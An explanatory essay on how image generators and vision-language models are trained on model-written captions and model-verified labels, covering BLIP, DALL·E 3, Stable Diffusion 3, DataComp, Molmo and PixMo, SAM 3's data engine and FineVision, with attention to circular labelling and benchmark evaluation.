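Web text makes a poor caption mostly because people rarely write it to describe a picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's paper on its image generator DALL·E 3, reports that such text tends to name the main subject but omit details such as the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign by a road. It seldom gives the number, position, colour or size of objects, or any words visible in the picture, and some of it is advertising or jokes. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen,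 Gadre and colleagues, 2023) shows a building among palm trees with the text "Italien - Ligurien" and a crowd of children in a gym with the text "image8.JPG". The file name is useless, but "Ligurien" (Liguria, in Italy) is a place name that a model would struggle to recover from the picture.

### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, combined recaptioning with filtering. The team, at the software company Salesforce, worked in five steps:

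1. They trained one model on 14 million images, most of them with web text. It learned to place matching images and texts close together, as CLIP does, to decide whether a text matches an image, and to write a text for an image.
2. They made two copies and tuned each on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions that people wrote. One copy became the captioner and the other the filter.
3. The captioner wrote one caption for every web image.
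4. The filter compared both the web text and the new caption with the image, and removed any text that it judged not to match.
5. A new model trained on the remaining pairs, together with the human-captioned images.

The team then asked models to find the right caption for a COCO photograph. A model trained on the original web text ranked a correct caption first for 78.4% of photographs. Using only the captioner or only the filter raised this to 79.1% or 79.7%, and using both raised it to 80.6%. The new dataset had 24.7 million texts instead of 15.3 million, so the gain might have come from longer training. To check, the team repeated the original texts to reach 24.7 million, and the result was 78.3%.

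A captioner can search for the most probable caption, or it can produce more varied captions by picking each word at random from the most likely candidates. The filter rejected more of the varied captions (25%, against 19%), but the model trained on them scored higher (80.6%, against 79.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that the most probable captions are common phrases, so the new model learns little from them.

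They also tested what happens when the captioner and the filter share most of their weights. The filter's rejection rate fell from 25% of texts to 8%, and the new model's score fell from 80.6% to 79.8%. The team attributes this mainly to confirmation bias, meaning that the filter accepts the captioner's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Tuning the two separately clearly helped, but both copies still started from the same model and learned from the same COCO captions, so they probably still shared some mistakes that can't be detected from the rejection rate.

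A caption can also be correct but lose information. The web text for a photograph of a castle gave the year of construction and mentioned an older wooden castle on the site. BLIP's caption was "a large building with a lot of windows on it".

### Recaptioning for DALL·E 3

An image generator learns to produce images that match a given text. If the training captions never mention sinks, the generator has little chance to learn what the word means and may ignore it in a prompt. OpenAI thought poor captions were a main reason generators ignored parts of their prompts.

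OpenAI's captioner was a language model that received each image as a CLIP vector. After training on web text, it left out details, as web text does. OpenAI therefore tuned one version on a small set of captions about the main subject, and another on long captions that also covered the background, style, colours and visible text. For one bathroom photograph, the first version wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The second added three pendant lights and a potted plant, and also called the bathroom luxurious and its atmosphere serene.

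Betker and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic captions by training three generators on the same images, with about a billion training examples each. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% long synthetic captions. Each generator made 50,000 images, and CLIP scored how well they matched the captions. With the original captions, the two generators trained on synthetic text scored slightly higher than the one trained only on original captions. Their lead was much larger with long synthetic captions, but this test favours them because the test captions came from the same captioner as the training captions.

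A further experiment compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long synthetic captions. The team dropped the 65% mixture midway because it scored far lower than the others. Among the remaining three, more synthetic text always gave a higher score, although later in training they all scored between about 29 and 30 on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. OpenAI used 95% for DALL·E 3.

The experiment had no generator trained on 100% synthetic captions, so it can't show whether the last 5% of original text matters. OpenAI kept some original text because a captioner's output may have patterns that are hard to notice, such as starting every caption with "a" or ending it with a full stop. A generator trained only on such text may work badly with prompts that people write differently.

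CLIP scores are also a weak test here, because the captioner used CLIP vectors. An error that CLIP tends to miss, such as a wrong number of objects, could pass from the caption to the generated image with little effect on the score.

Because DALL·E 3 was trained on long captions, it works best with long prompts. Most people write short ones, so OpenAI also depends on GPT-4 to expand them. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged 70.4% of DALL·E 3's pictures correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with expanded ones. This judge did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that required counting, so OpenAI also asked people to compare pictures. People preferred DALL·E 3's pictures to its predecessor's, but DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the captions.

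Betker and colleagues attributed two of DALL·E 3's faults to the captioner. The captioner was unreliable about where objects are, and DALL·E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, even when the correct name was printed in a botanical drawing, and DALL·E 3 often fails when a prompt names a species. The researchers didn't test these explanations by retraining with a better captioner.

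### An equal mixture in Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI was more cautious about replacing original text. To train its generator Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) used CogVLM, an existing VLM, to caption half of the training examples and kept the original text for the other half (*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). They were concerned that a generator trained on synthetic captions might forget concepts that the VLM doesn't know.

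They trained two small generators for the same number of steps, one on original captions and one on the equal mixture. They then used GenEval, an automatic test, to check whether the pictures contained what the prompts specified.

| What the prompt tests | Original captions | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Two objects | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Number of objects | 33.4% | 41.6% |
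| Colour | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Colours assigned to the right objects | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Overall | 43.3% | 49.8% |

The gains are largest for object positions and for matching colours to objects, where web text is weakest. Scores for single objects and simple colours fell slightly. Esser and colleagues didn't train a generator on synthetic captions alone, and GenEval doesn't test rare concepts, so their reason for keeping half of the original text is plausible but untested.

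In the same paper's comparison of generators, DALL·E 3 got 43% of the position prompts right, more than any other model listed, including the largest Stable Diffusion 3. So even a captioner that is unreliable about positions may be better than web text that hardly mentions them.

Recaptioning replaces only the text. Web crawls now also contain AI-made images, so a new image generator can learn from model output in the pictures as well as the captions. Before training at full scale, Stability AI removed sexual content, images with low predicted aesthetic quality, and near-duplicates. None of these filters targets AI-made images, and an aesthetic filter might even favour them if they look polished.

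### Where original captions win

Nguyen and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of mixtures, using the DataComp benchmark. They had BLIP2, BLIP's successor, write captions for the images in CommonPool, then trained new CLIP models on different combinations of original and synthetic text. Each model processed as many examples as there were pairs in the pool. They used CLIP scores to choose which pairs to keep and averaged the results over DataComp's 38 tests.

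| Captions used | ImageNet, 128 million pairs | Average, 128 million | ImageNet, 1.28 billion pairs | Average, 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all | 17.6% | 0.258 | 45.9% | 0.437 |
| BLIP2, all | 28.1% | 0.357 | 48.7% | 0.505 |
| Original, top 30% | 27.3% | 0.328 | 57.8% | 0.529 |
| BLIP2, top 50% | 30.2% | 0.370 | 52.6% | 0.522 |
| Original for the top 30%, BLIP2 for other images if the score is high enough | 31.7% | 0.368 | 59.8% | 0.551 |

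With 128 million pairs, synthetic captions alone beat filtered original captions both on ImageNet and on the average. With 1.28 billion pairs, they were 5.2 percentage points behind on ImageNet and slightly behind on the average. When the team also selected images that resembled ImageNet, the ImageNet gap grew to 9.8 points, with 63.1% for original captions and 53.3% for synthetic ones. The mixture of both reached 64.3%. A builder with a small pool might therefore conclude that the original captions are unnecessary and discover the mistake only at a larger scale.

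These rows also differ in which images they include. In a cleaner test on the smaller pool, the team took the 30% of images with the best original captions and replaced only the text. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, while the average rose from 0.328 to 0.346. Much of the benefit came from matching photographs with descriptions, where scores rose by more than half.

Recaptioning a dataset that has already passed a strict filter may gain little. LAION used BLIP to recaption 600 million images from its collection. On a sample of 100 million, Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on BLIP's captions did much worse than models trained on the original text. BLIP2's captions closed three quarters of the gap on ImageNet. When the team removed BLIP2 captions that scored below LAION's own threshold, the remaining captions were about as good as the original text.

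These models and datasets also form a loop. CLIP filtered LAION-400M, and BLIP2 trained partly on LAION-400M and on captions from BLIP. New CLIP models then trained on BLIP2 captions that had passed another CLIP filter. The loop is not fully closed, because the original web text and the independent tests come from outside it.

### Lost words and names

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that synthetic captions fall behind in large datasets because they are too alike. Individual BLIP2 captions tend to have more words than web captions, and more of those words describe visible things. But a large set of BLIP2 captions contained fewer different nouns and three-word sequences than web captions did, and the gap widened as the sample grew. Another possible cause is that the choice of images matters more in large pools. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

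Tuning a captioner on COCO reduces the variety further. The team compared BLIP2 with CoCa, another captioner, before and after tuning. They counted the distinct three-word sequences in a million captions from each, then trained CLIP models on the captions. The last column shows how well those models match photographs with captions on Flickr30K, another human-captioned collection.

| Captioner | Different three-word sequences | ImageNet | Matching photographs and captions |
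|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP2, tuned on COCO | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| CoCa | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, tuned on COCO | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Tuning raised BLIP2's score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, from 80.6 to 119.7. But a model trained on the tuned captioner's captions did worse on ImageNet than one trained on the untuned captioner's. Agreement with human captions is thus a poor guide for choosing a captioner when those captions have a narrow, plain style and the new model needs a wide vocabulary.

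In the team's sample captions, untuned BLIP2 keeps more of the names found in the web text but can get them wrong, while the tuned version leaves them out. One web text names a 2003 Mercedes-Benz C240. BLIP2 captioned the image "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", and the tuned version described a blue Mercedes parked next to yellow cars. For an aerial photograph of a house with a pool, the web text gave a street address. BLIP2 gave a different address, evidently invented, and the tuned version mentioned only the house, the pool and the yard. When the original text contains the correct name, the simplest remedy is to keep some original captions.

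Nguyen and colleagues compared two models with similar ImageNet accuracy, one trained on original captions and one on synthetic captions, and found that neither was consistently better on living or non-living things. The comparison used the smaller pool, and such broad categories could hide a loss from synthetic captions on rare breeds or products.

Changing the training captions also changed how accurately models classified faces as male or female. The model trained on filtered original captions was right for 88.8% of white men but only 47.1% of white women. With filtered BLIP2 captions, the figures were 73.7% and 70.8%. The results for other groups moved in the same direction. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the gap narrowed partly because the model made more errors on men.

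### Rewriting the data with models

Developers of VLMs face the same choice for the questions and answers that teach a model to follow instructions. *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) introduced a training set of about 12 million examples drawn from many open datasets on photographs, documents, charts, mathematics and other subjects. Open models rewrote the answers to make them longer and spell out the reasoning.

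DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, started with the dataset's 10 million single-image examples in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026). The team removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mixture of subjects and added more synthetic data. They then trained models on the original and the curated data, using the same model design, training procedure and number of training tokens.

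Curation raised the average score over 20 benchmarks by 13.0, 11.7 and 14.0 percentage points for models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The 2-billion-parameter model came within 1.8 points of Qwen3-VL-2B with about 87 times less training compute. Comparing training compute leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic data.

The gain was uneven across the 20 benchmarks. It averaged 15.4 points on the eleven that had guided the team's choice of data and 7.2 on the other nine. Four of the eleven test whether a model can locate an object described in text, and the average gain on the remaining seven was 4.8 points. The four location tests therefore contributed about 58% of the total improvement, and the average gain on the other 16 benchmarks was about 6 points.

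Six points is still a large gain for changing only the data, and scores improved on all nine benchmarks that hadn't guided the work. But the team changed the filtering, the mixture and the synthetic data together, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much the model-written text contributed. The baseline also contained rewritten answers, so the study has no version with only human text. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result.

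### Paying people to describe images aloud

In *Molmo and PixMo*, by contrast, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) built the Molmo family of VLMs and the PixMo datasets without using text from other VLMs. Many open models had learned from the output of closed models such as GPT-4V. The team, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, avoided this mainly because it regarded such models as copies that teach researchers little about how to build a good VLM from scratch.

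People asked to type long captions mention only a few prominent things, type slowly, and can paste in text from a VLM. Deitke and colleagues asked them to speak instead, for at least 60 seconds and later 90, and gave them seven questions to cover. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model without image input tidied the text. The recordings were also evidence that a person had produced the description. The resulting dataset has 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

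The 1.3 million recordings come to at least 21,700 hours of speech. BLIP2 could caption the same images in under three hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, at the 75 images per second that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Even captioning DataComp's 1.28 billion images took only 4,740 chip-hours. A model would take longer to write a 196-word caption than one of BLIP2's much shorter ones, but people would still cost far more.

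For that effort, the human captions gave about the same quality as captions from a strong VLM. Deitke and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Molmo on different captions:

| Captions used in training | Caption score | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None from PixMo | – | 74.9% |
| ShareGPT4V/o, captions by GPT models, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9% |
| PixMo, by people, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3% |
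| PixMo, by people, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9% |
| The same 712,000 images, by GPT-4o | 52.9 | 77.5% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in who or what wrote the captions. The model trained on people's captions had a slightly higher caption score, while the one trained on GPT-4o's captions did slightly better on the benchmarks. The caption score compares a model's statements with spoken descriptions of other images, which probably favours a model trained on spoken descriptions. When people compared answers to 500 questions, they preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions 55% of the time, excluding ties. Deitke and colleagues accept that copying closed models may work well, and defend their policy on other grounds.

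The table also suggests that using fewer human captions could save money, since a quarter of them brought 1.4 of the 2.0 points gained on the benchmarks. The older GPT captions did poorly even with a similar number of images, which suggests that the choice of images and the quality of the captioner matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

For some tasks, the team labelled images without using people or a VLM. They drew 826,000 clock faces with software, so they knew the exact time shown on each one, and these synthetic labels can't contain a captioning model's errors. The 7-billion-parameter Molmo then read 68% of clocks in real images correctly, compared with under 3% for GPT-4o.

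The policy kept other VLMs' text out of the training data but didn't entirely remove their influence. GPT-4o calculated the caption score, and the team used that score for most decisions about the model's design and its caption training. If GPT-4o systematically missed some kind of error, the team would have had less reason to correct it.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and relaxed the rule to exclude only closed VLMs. People again describe the clips aloud, but the original Molmo also captions individual frames, and a language model merges the two. The merged captions average 924 words per video, compared with 547 in a large dataset of model-written captions. The frame captions supply details that people leave out, but they also pass Molmo's mistakes to its successor.

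For questions about videos, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafts answers from a caption written by an early version of Molmo2, and people accept or correct those answers. Claude can process images, but here it receives only text. Clark and colleagues also had models write 1.3 million question-answer pairs with no human answers.

Molmo2 still relies heavily on human work for what it does best, pointing to things in videos. The team collected more than 650,000 examples of people doing this, including pointing to visual defects in AI-generated clips. On a pointing test, Molmo2 scored 38.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.0. People placed the points, but a language model wrote the requests from captions by an early Molmo2, so the requests are less likely to mention objects that the captioner tends to overlook.

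## SAM 3 and its model verifiers

Omissions do more damage when a model is learning to mark objects than when an image generator is learning from captions. An image generator can still learn about a bathtub from a caption that leaves out the sink. But a model learning to mark objects is trained to treat everything unmarked as background, so if a label covers only five of the six hens in a photograph, the model learns that the sixth isn't a hen.

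Meta had to avoid such omissions in millions of images for SAM 3, which it released in November 2025. A user types a short phrase such as "brown hen", and SAM 3 outlines every matching object in an image or follows each one through a video. These outlines, called *masks*, record exactly which pixels belong to each object. People are slow at drawing masks, so Meta had models propose and check them, and sent people mainly the failures. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) call this process a *data engine* in *SAM 3*.

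### One photograph through the data engine

Suppose a photograph shows six brown hens in a farmyard, one of them half hidden behind a bucket.

1. A VLM captions the photograph, and a language model picks phrases out of the caption, such as "brown hen".
2. SAM 3 receives the photograph and the phrase and returns six masks. Five cover hens and one covers a brown sack.
3. In *mask verification*, a verifier looks at each mask separately. It accepts the five hens, whose masks fit the phrase and have no holes or missing parts, and rejects the sack.
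4. In *exhaustivity verification*, a verifier looks at the photograph with the accepted masks and decides whether any brown hen still lacks one. If none did, the photograph and phrase would go straight into the dataset. Here the hidden hen has no mask, so the pair goes to a person.
5. The person clicks on the sixth hen, and the original SAM turns the clicks into a mask. If a flock is too dense to separate, one mask can cover the whole group.

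People can also reject a phrase that is too vague to mask, such as "sunlight", or one they are still unsure about after looking it up. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, partly because the most disputed cases drop out.

The engine also pairs photographs with phrases for things that aren't there, such as "turkey". The correct label for such a *negative* has no masks. The exhaustivity verifier can check this too, because a photograph with no masks and no unmasked turkey contains no turkey.

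### Four phases

In the first phase, people did all the verification. SAM 3 didn't exist yet, so an older detector drew boxes and SAM 2 turned them into masks. BLIP2 wrote the captions. Carion and colleagues trained the first SAM 3 on the resulting data and used it to propose masks from then on.

Models took over much of the verification in the second phase. In the third, the team extended the engine to 15 datasets and took rarer phrases from alt text and from a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts based on Wikidata. They retrained SAM 3 six times in the second phase and seven times in the third, when they also updated the verifiers three times. In the fourth phase, which covered video, people verified all the labels.

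| Phase | Who verified | Images or videos | Pairs with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.2 million images | 4.3 million |
| 2 | Models and people | 2.4 million images | 122.2 million |
| 3 | Mostly models | 1.6 million images | 19.5 million |
| 4 | People | 52,500 videos | 134,000 |

The image phases produced *SA-Co/HQ*, a dataset with 52 million masks. Negatives make up 88.5% of its pairs. Meta also ran the mature engine without people to make *SA-Co/SYN*, which has 39 million images and 1.4 billion masks.

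### How Meta trained the verifiers

In the first phase, people accepted or rejected a large number of masks, and Carion and colleagues used those decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, one of Meta's own VLMs. For each mask, the verifier receives a wide view with a box around the object, a close-up with the mask drawn on it, and a short version of the human annotators' guidelines. It then chooses one of five answers about the mask. To check exhaustivity, it receives a view with boxes around all the accepted objects and chooses one of six answers. The probability Llama assigns to each answer is used as its confidence.

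The team first trained one shared verifier on more than 200 million examples from both tasks. Some came from the correction step, where a mask that a person added served as an example of a good mask, and a finished correction as an example of a complete set. The team then tuned a copy of the verifier for each task, using roughly 10 million high-quality human annotations per task.

The first phase had only 4.3 million pairs, so most of the 200 million examples probably came from later phases, when models did much of the verifying. If so, the shared verifier was trained partly on earlier models' decisions, and its link to human judgement depends heavily on the final tuning.

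Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on artificial errors that included no moderately misplaced boxes, which are probably the hardest to judge. The good boxes in its training data overlapped the original by at least 75% (the shared area divided by the combined area), and the shifted ones by at most 40%. Meta trained its verifiers on mistakes that its models actually made, including borderline ones, but only a developer that can pay for millions of human decisions can take this approach.

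### What "matches humans" means

Carion and colleagues tested the verifiers on items that several people had reviewed. They held out one person's answer, treated the majority answer of the others as correct, and measured how often the model and the held-out person matched it. On masks, the model matched the majority 77.7% of the time and the person 75.0%. On exhaustivity, the model matched it 81.1% of the time and the person 81.8%.

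The averages hide some differences between types of image. For exhaustivity on everyday concepts such as "bunk bed", people scored 91.5% and the model 88.4%. On stock photographs with many objects, the model scored 76.8% and people 73.8%.

"Matches humans" thus means that the model agrees with a group of annotators about as often as one more annotator would, not that it is right as often as the group. Suppose each annotator gets 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of the others. The majority answer of three annotators is then right 94% of the time, and a fourth annotator agrees with it about 81% of the time. A verifier that was always right would agree with it 94% of the time, so one that agrees 81% of the time still makes many mistakes of its own.

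Those mistakes are also more likely to be systematic than the slips of many different annotators, but the test counts both kinds of error equally. The test can't reveal an error that most annotators make, because a model that copies the error is marked correct. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that words can mean different things in different regions, and that their annotators don't represent everyone who will use SAM 3.

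### Where the time savings come from

The team timed four ways of labelling the same food and drink images, which are slow to label because annotators often have to look up the phrase. Neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on such images.

| Method | Object absent | Object present | Average for Meta's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws every mask | 71 seconds | 236 seconds | 90 seconds |
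| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 70 | 205 | 86 |
| People verify, check completeness and correct as separate tasks | 30 | 207 | 50 |
| Models verify and people correct | 6 | 152 | 23 |

Giving annotators SAM 3's masks saved almost no time by itself. Splitting the work into simple tasks saved more, even before models verified anything. The model verifiers then cut the average annotation time from 50 seconds to 23, which is the basis for Meta's statement that they more than doubled the engine's output.

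That doubling depends on the large share of negatives, or phrases for absent objects, which accounted for about 21 of the 27 seconds saved. If half the phrases had been for objects that were present, the average would have fallen from about 119 seconds to 79, a 1.5-times speedup. A developer with few negatives can therefore expect a smaller speedup than Meta reported.

On video, the engine was slower than drawing from scratch, even though people did all the work in both cases. Annotators who started from proposals took 3,221 seconds per phrase, compared with 2,307 from scratch. They also marked 9% more objects, so the proposals seem to have helped them notice objects they would have missed.

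### What the verifiers add to SAM 3

The verifiers can improve SAM 3's labels only if they catch its mistakes. Carion and colleagues tested this by adding the verifiers to a finished SAM 3 and scoring the combination on *SA-Co/Gold*, the part of their benchmark in which most pairs that contain objects have labels from three people.

Their score multiplies two measures. One is an F1 score for the masks, which they calculate only on images that contain the object:

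F1 = 2 × correct masks / (2 × correct masks + false masks + missed objects)

In the farmyard, SAM 3 found five hens, masked one sack and missed one hen, so its F1 is 10 / (10 + 1 + 1), or 83%. A mask counts as correct if its overlap with a human mask reaches a set threshold, and the team averages F1 over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The other measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, shows how well the model judges whether the object is in the image. It is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. SAM 3 had an F1 of 65.9 and a coefficient of 0.82, and multiplying them gives a score of 54.0.

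When the exhaustivity verifier decided whether the object was present, the score rose to 61.2. Removing the masks that the mask verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. People scored 72.8, so the two verifiers together closed 44% of the gap between the model's original score and the human score. The gain was largest for phrases with an attribute, such as "pink rose", where the score rose from 54.2 to 70.9. In crowded scenes it rose only from 60.3 to 62.7.

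The verifiers evidently recognise things that SAM 3 doesn't, especially whether a phrase fits what is in the picture. Retraining SAM 3 on labels the verifiers have checked can therefore teach it something new.

### The food experiment

To find out how much SAM 3 learns this way, the team removed all food and drink data from the training of both SAM 3 and the verifiers. They then made three training sets for food and drink:

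- *Raw pseudo-labels*: SAM 3's own masks, with no checking. SAM 3 didn't know many of the specific concepts, so the team gave it a broader word that it handled well. For "kefir" this might be "drink".
- *Model-verified labels*: the same masks after both model verifiers had checked them.
- *Human-verified labels*: the same masks after people had checked them and added what was missing.

The team fine-tuned the same base model on increasing amounts of each set and tested it on the food images in SA-Co/Gold. In one version of the experiment, half the training data came from SA-Co/HQ and covered other subjects.

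With this mixture, raw pseudo-labels helped a little. Model-verified labels helped far more, and eventually matched human-verified labels as the amount of data grew. The student also outperformed its teacher, the combination of SAM 3 and the verifiers that had labelled the food data. Carion and colleagues attribute this to the high-quality general data.

Without the general data, all three sets gave worse results, and model-verified labels fell further behind human-verified ones. The main fault was missing objects, because nobody had added the ones SAM 3 overlooked. The general data may have made up for this by continuing to show the model complete sets of masks.

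This is good evidence that checking, and not just more data, made the pseudo-labels useful, because the raw and model-verified sets began with the same masks. Meta describes the result as adaptation without human annotation, which is true only of the food images. People had labelled the general data and taught the verifiers how to judge masks. Llama 3.2 had presumably also learned about many foods before Meta turned it into a verifier. The experiment covers only food, which is common on the web. SAM 3 does badly on medical terms and aircraft types, and a verifier that had seen few examples of these might not help.

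### What human correction still adds

Carion and colleagues found that, at full scale, models trained with synthetic data (SA-Co/SYN) scored lower than those trained with human-corrected data (SA-Co/HQ). The scores were 42.5 and 49.0 on general web images, and 37.4 and 59.9 on food and drink.

These don't match the scores in the paper's own tables, which give 34.5 and 40.3 for web images and 30.1 and 53.3 for food. The discussion may use results from an earlier version of the experiment. Either way, the gap is about 6 points on web images and 23 on food. In the tables, every model also trained on existing public datasets, so none of them learned from synthetic data alone:

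| Training data | All of SA-Co/Gold | Web images | Food and drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Plus 45% of SA-Co/SYN | 32.8 | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| Plus 1% of SA-Co/HQ | 34.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| Plus 4% of SA-Co/HQ | 37.3 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| Plus all of SA-Co/HQ | 45.5 | 40.3 | 53.3 |

Overall, 1% of SA-Co/HQ, or about 52,000 images, improved results more than nearly 18 million synthetic ones. Label quality explains only part of this difference. SA-Co/HQ covers the same subjects as the benchmark, including food, whereas SA-Co/SYN contains only general web images, with phrases from captions and alt text. That difference in coverage explains most of the food gap, which closed in the food experiment once the team made synthetic labels for food images. The smaller gap on web images better measures what human correction adds, and the team attributes it to the lack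 of a correction step in SA-Co/SYN.

The two datasets also complement each other. The model scored 45.5 when trained on the public datasets and all of SA-Co/HQ, and 47.4 when the synthetic data was added.

Meta used SA-Co/SYN only in the second of SAM 3's four training stages. The first stage trains the image and text encoders on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, and the second teaches the model to find as many concepts as possible. In the third, which processes about 3% as many examples as the second, SAM 3 learns a separate score for whether the concept is in the image. Incomplete or mistaken labels are especially harmful in this stage, so the team kept only the data it considered most reliable and dropped SA-Co/SYN. In one SA-Co/SYN image, the verifier had marked some of the 19 phrases as incompletely masked, and no person had added the missing masks.

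SA-Co/HQ isn't entirely human-checked either. If both model verifiers approved a pair, it could enter the dataset without anyone looking at it.

### How circular the loop is

SAM 3 trains on masks proposed by its earlier versions, which on its own would be the most direct form of circular labelling. The verifiers prevent a closed loop because they learned from human decisions and started from a different model. Human corrections add objects that SAM 3 missed, and the food experiment suggests that the loop would achieve little without such checks.

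The verifiers' training on human labels doesn't fully transfer to new kinds of image. The mask verifier usually matched people on a new subject immediately, but the exhaustivity verifier usually did worse than people until the team gave it several thousand human-labelled examples from that subject. This is a small number compared with the millions of labels the verifier can then produce, but Meta still needed people whenever it moved to a new subject. It also had to collect some human labels on each new subject to check whether the verifier was good enough.

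SAM 3 also influences which negatives it is trained on. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, the engine generates related phrases, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and runs SAM 3 on them. If SAM 3 finds nothing, the engine discards the phrase as too easy. If SAM 3 wrongly masks the Siamese cat, the phrase becomes a *hard negative*. Training on these corrects SAM 3's mistakes instead of repeating them. With 30 hard negatives per image, the model's score rose from 28.3 to 43.0. Almost all of the gain came from detecting more accurately whether the object was present, as the F1 score for masks hardly changed.

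This selection also keeps some proposed negatives that are actually in the picture, because SAM 3 finds masks for those too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed negatives are present, and that SAM 3 masks 80% of those and 20% of the truly absent ones. It then masks 40 present objects and 190 absent ones, so the share of false negatives rises from 5% to 17%. The engine removes some of these by requiring the new mask to overlap the original object, which rules out a real tabby elsewhere in the room. A person or the exhaustivity verifier has to catch the rest. In SA-Co/SYN only the verifier checks them, and each one it misses trains SAM 3 to reject a correct mask.

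The most serious remaining risk is a mistake that SAM 3 and the verifiers share. If SAM 3 overlooks a hen behind a bucket and the exhaustivity verifier does too, the image-phrase pair enters the dataset as complete. People mostly see pairs the verifier has rejected, so their corrections can't reveal the ones it wrongly accepts. Regular human checks of a random sample of accepted pairs would reveal these errors.

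### Whether the benchmark began with SAM 3's masks

A benchmark that people labelled independently could expose such shared mistakes, but the paper gives two accounts of how people labelled SA-Co/Gold. In the section on human performance, annotators draw the masks from scratch without seeing any from SAM 3. In the annotation card at the end, they check masks that SAM 3 proposed, and all three annotators must approve a mask. Each account may be true of a different part of the work, but Carion and colleagues don't reconcile them. For SA-Co/Silver, where each pair has one human annotation, the card also describes people starting from proposed masks.

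If annotators started from SAM 3's masks, its outlines would match theirs unusually closely, which matters at an overlap threshold of 95%. They might also leave out objects that SAM 3 had missed. Even when annotators drew masks from scratch, they used the original SAM, a model from the same family.

SAM 3's lead doesn't seem to depend mainly on this. On SA-Co/Gold it scored 54.1, and the best rival, a version of the detector OWLv2, scored 24.6. On SA-Co/Bronze, whose masks come from existing datasets or from SAM 2, SAM 3 scored 42.6 and the best rival 12.5. But on LVIS, an older benchmark with about 1,200 object classes, SAM 3 scored 37.2 on the same measure and its closest listed rival 35.1. The team had tuned several rivals' settings on LVIS, which helped those rivals there. SAM 3's advantage is largest on Meta's own collection of unusual phrases and negatives, which resembles SAM 3's training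 data.

The human score of 72.8 also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which annotations the team compared. For each pair with three annotations, the team compared the two that agreed most, and it scored SAM 3 against the annotation that best matched the model's output. On these pairs, people scored 76.2 by this method but only 55.5 when the team picked two annotators at random. Much of the apparent error on this task is disagreement about what a phrase covers, such as whether a mask for "person" should include a backpack.

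### Similar designs in 2026

Later projects divide the work between people and models differently. *RSReasoner* (2026) builds a dataset for finding objects in geographic imagery from indirect descriptions. People inspected all 165,023 candidate masks and kept 147,472. A model then wrote a query for each remaining mask, and another model verified the queries.

To choose that verifier, the team labelled 503 queries by hand, 456 valid and 47 invalid. A model that accepted every query would have been right 91% of the time. Several models scored high on finding valid queries but also let many invalid ones through, so the team chose Qwen3.7-Plus, which was stricter. It kept 106,610 queries, and people approved 95.5% of a random sample of 6,523 of them.

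If the 503 queries were typical, the verifier was so strict that it removed about 32,000 valid queries, along with roughly 9,000 of the 13,800 or so invalid ones in the full set. That loss may be acceptable when a model can easily write more queries, but the filtering could also remove unusual examples, as CLIP filters do. The human check covered only queries that the verifier had kept, so it can't show what kinds of valid query were lost.

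*VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models give correct visual reasons for their answers, used three model verifiers. Each saw the image with several candidate masks outlined on it and either chose one or rejected them all. All three made the same choice relatively rarely over 35,748 decisions. *VIGOR* treats this as a sign that the verifiers complement each other. Their disagreement also means that the accepted mask often depends on which verifier a developer uses. An engine with a single verifier for each task, such as Meta's, can't detect such cases because it has no second verifier's choice to compare.

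## FineVision and its model-assigned quality ratings

Meta trained its verifiers on a very large number of human decisions, which few developers can afford to collect. A much cheaper option is to have an existing model rate every training example on a short written scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tried this in 2025 on FineVision, its open dataset for training VLMs. Models it trained only on the higher-rated examples did worse than a model trained on everything.

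### What FineVision contains

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merges more than 200 public datasets into a collection of 185 subsets with 24.3 million samples. A sample is usually an image with questions and answers about it, and each question with its answer is a *turn*. The collection has 88.9 million turns and 17.3 million images, which include photographs, charts, scanned documents, handwriting and screenshots. About a third of the samples contain only text.

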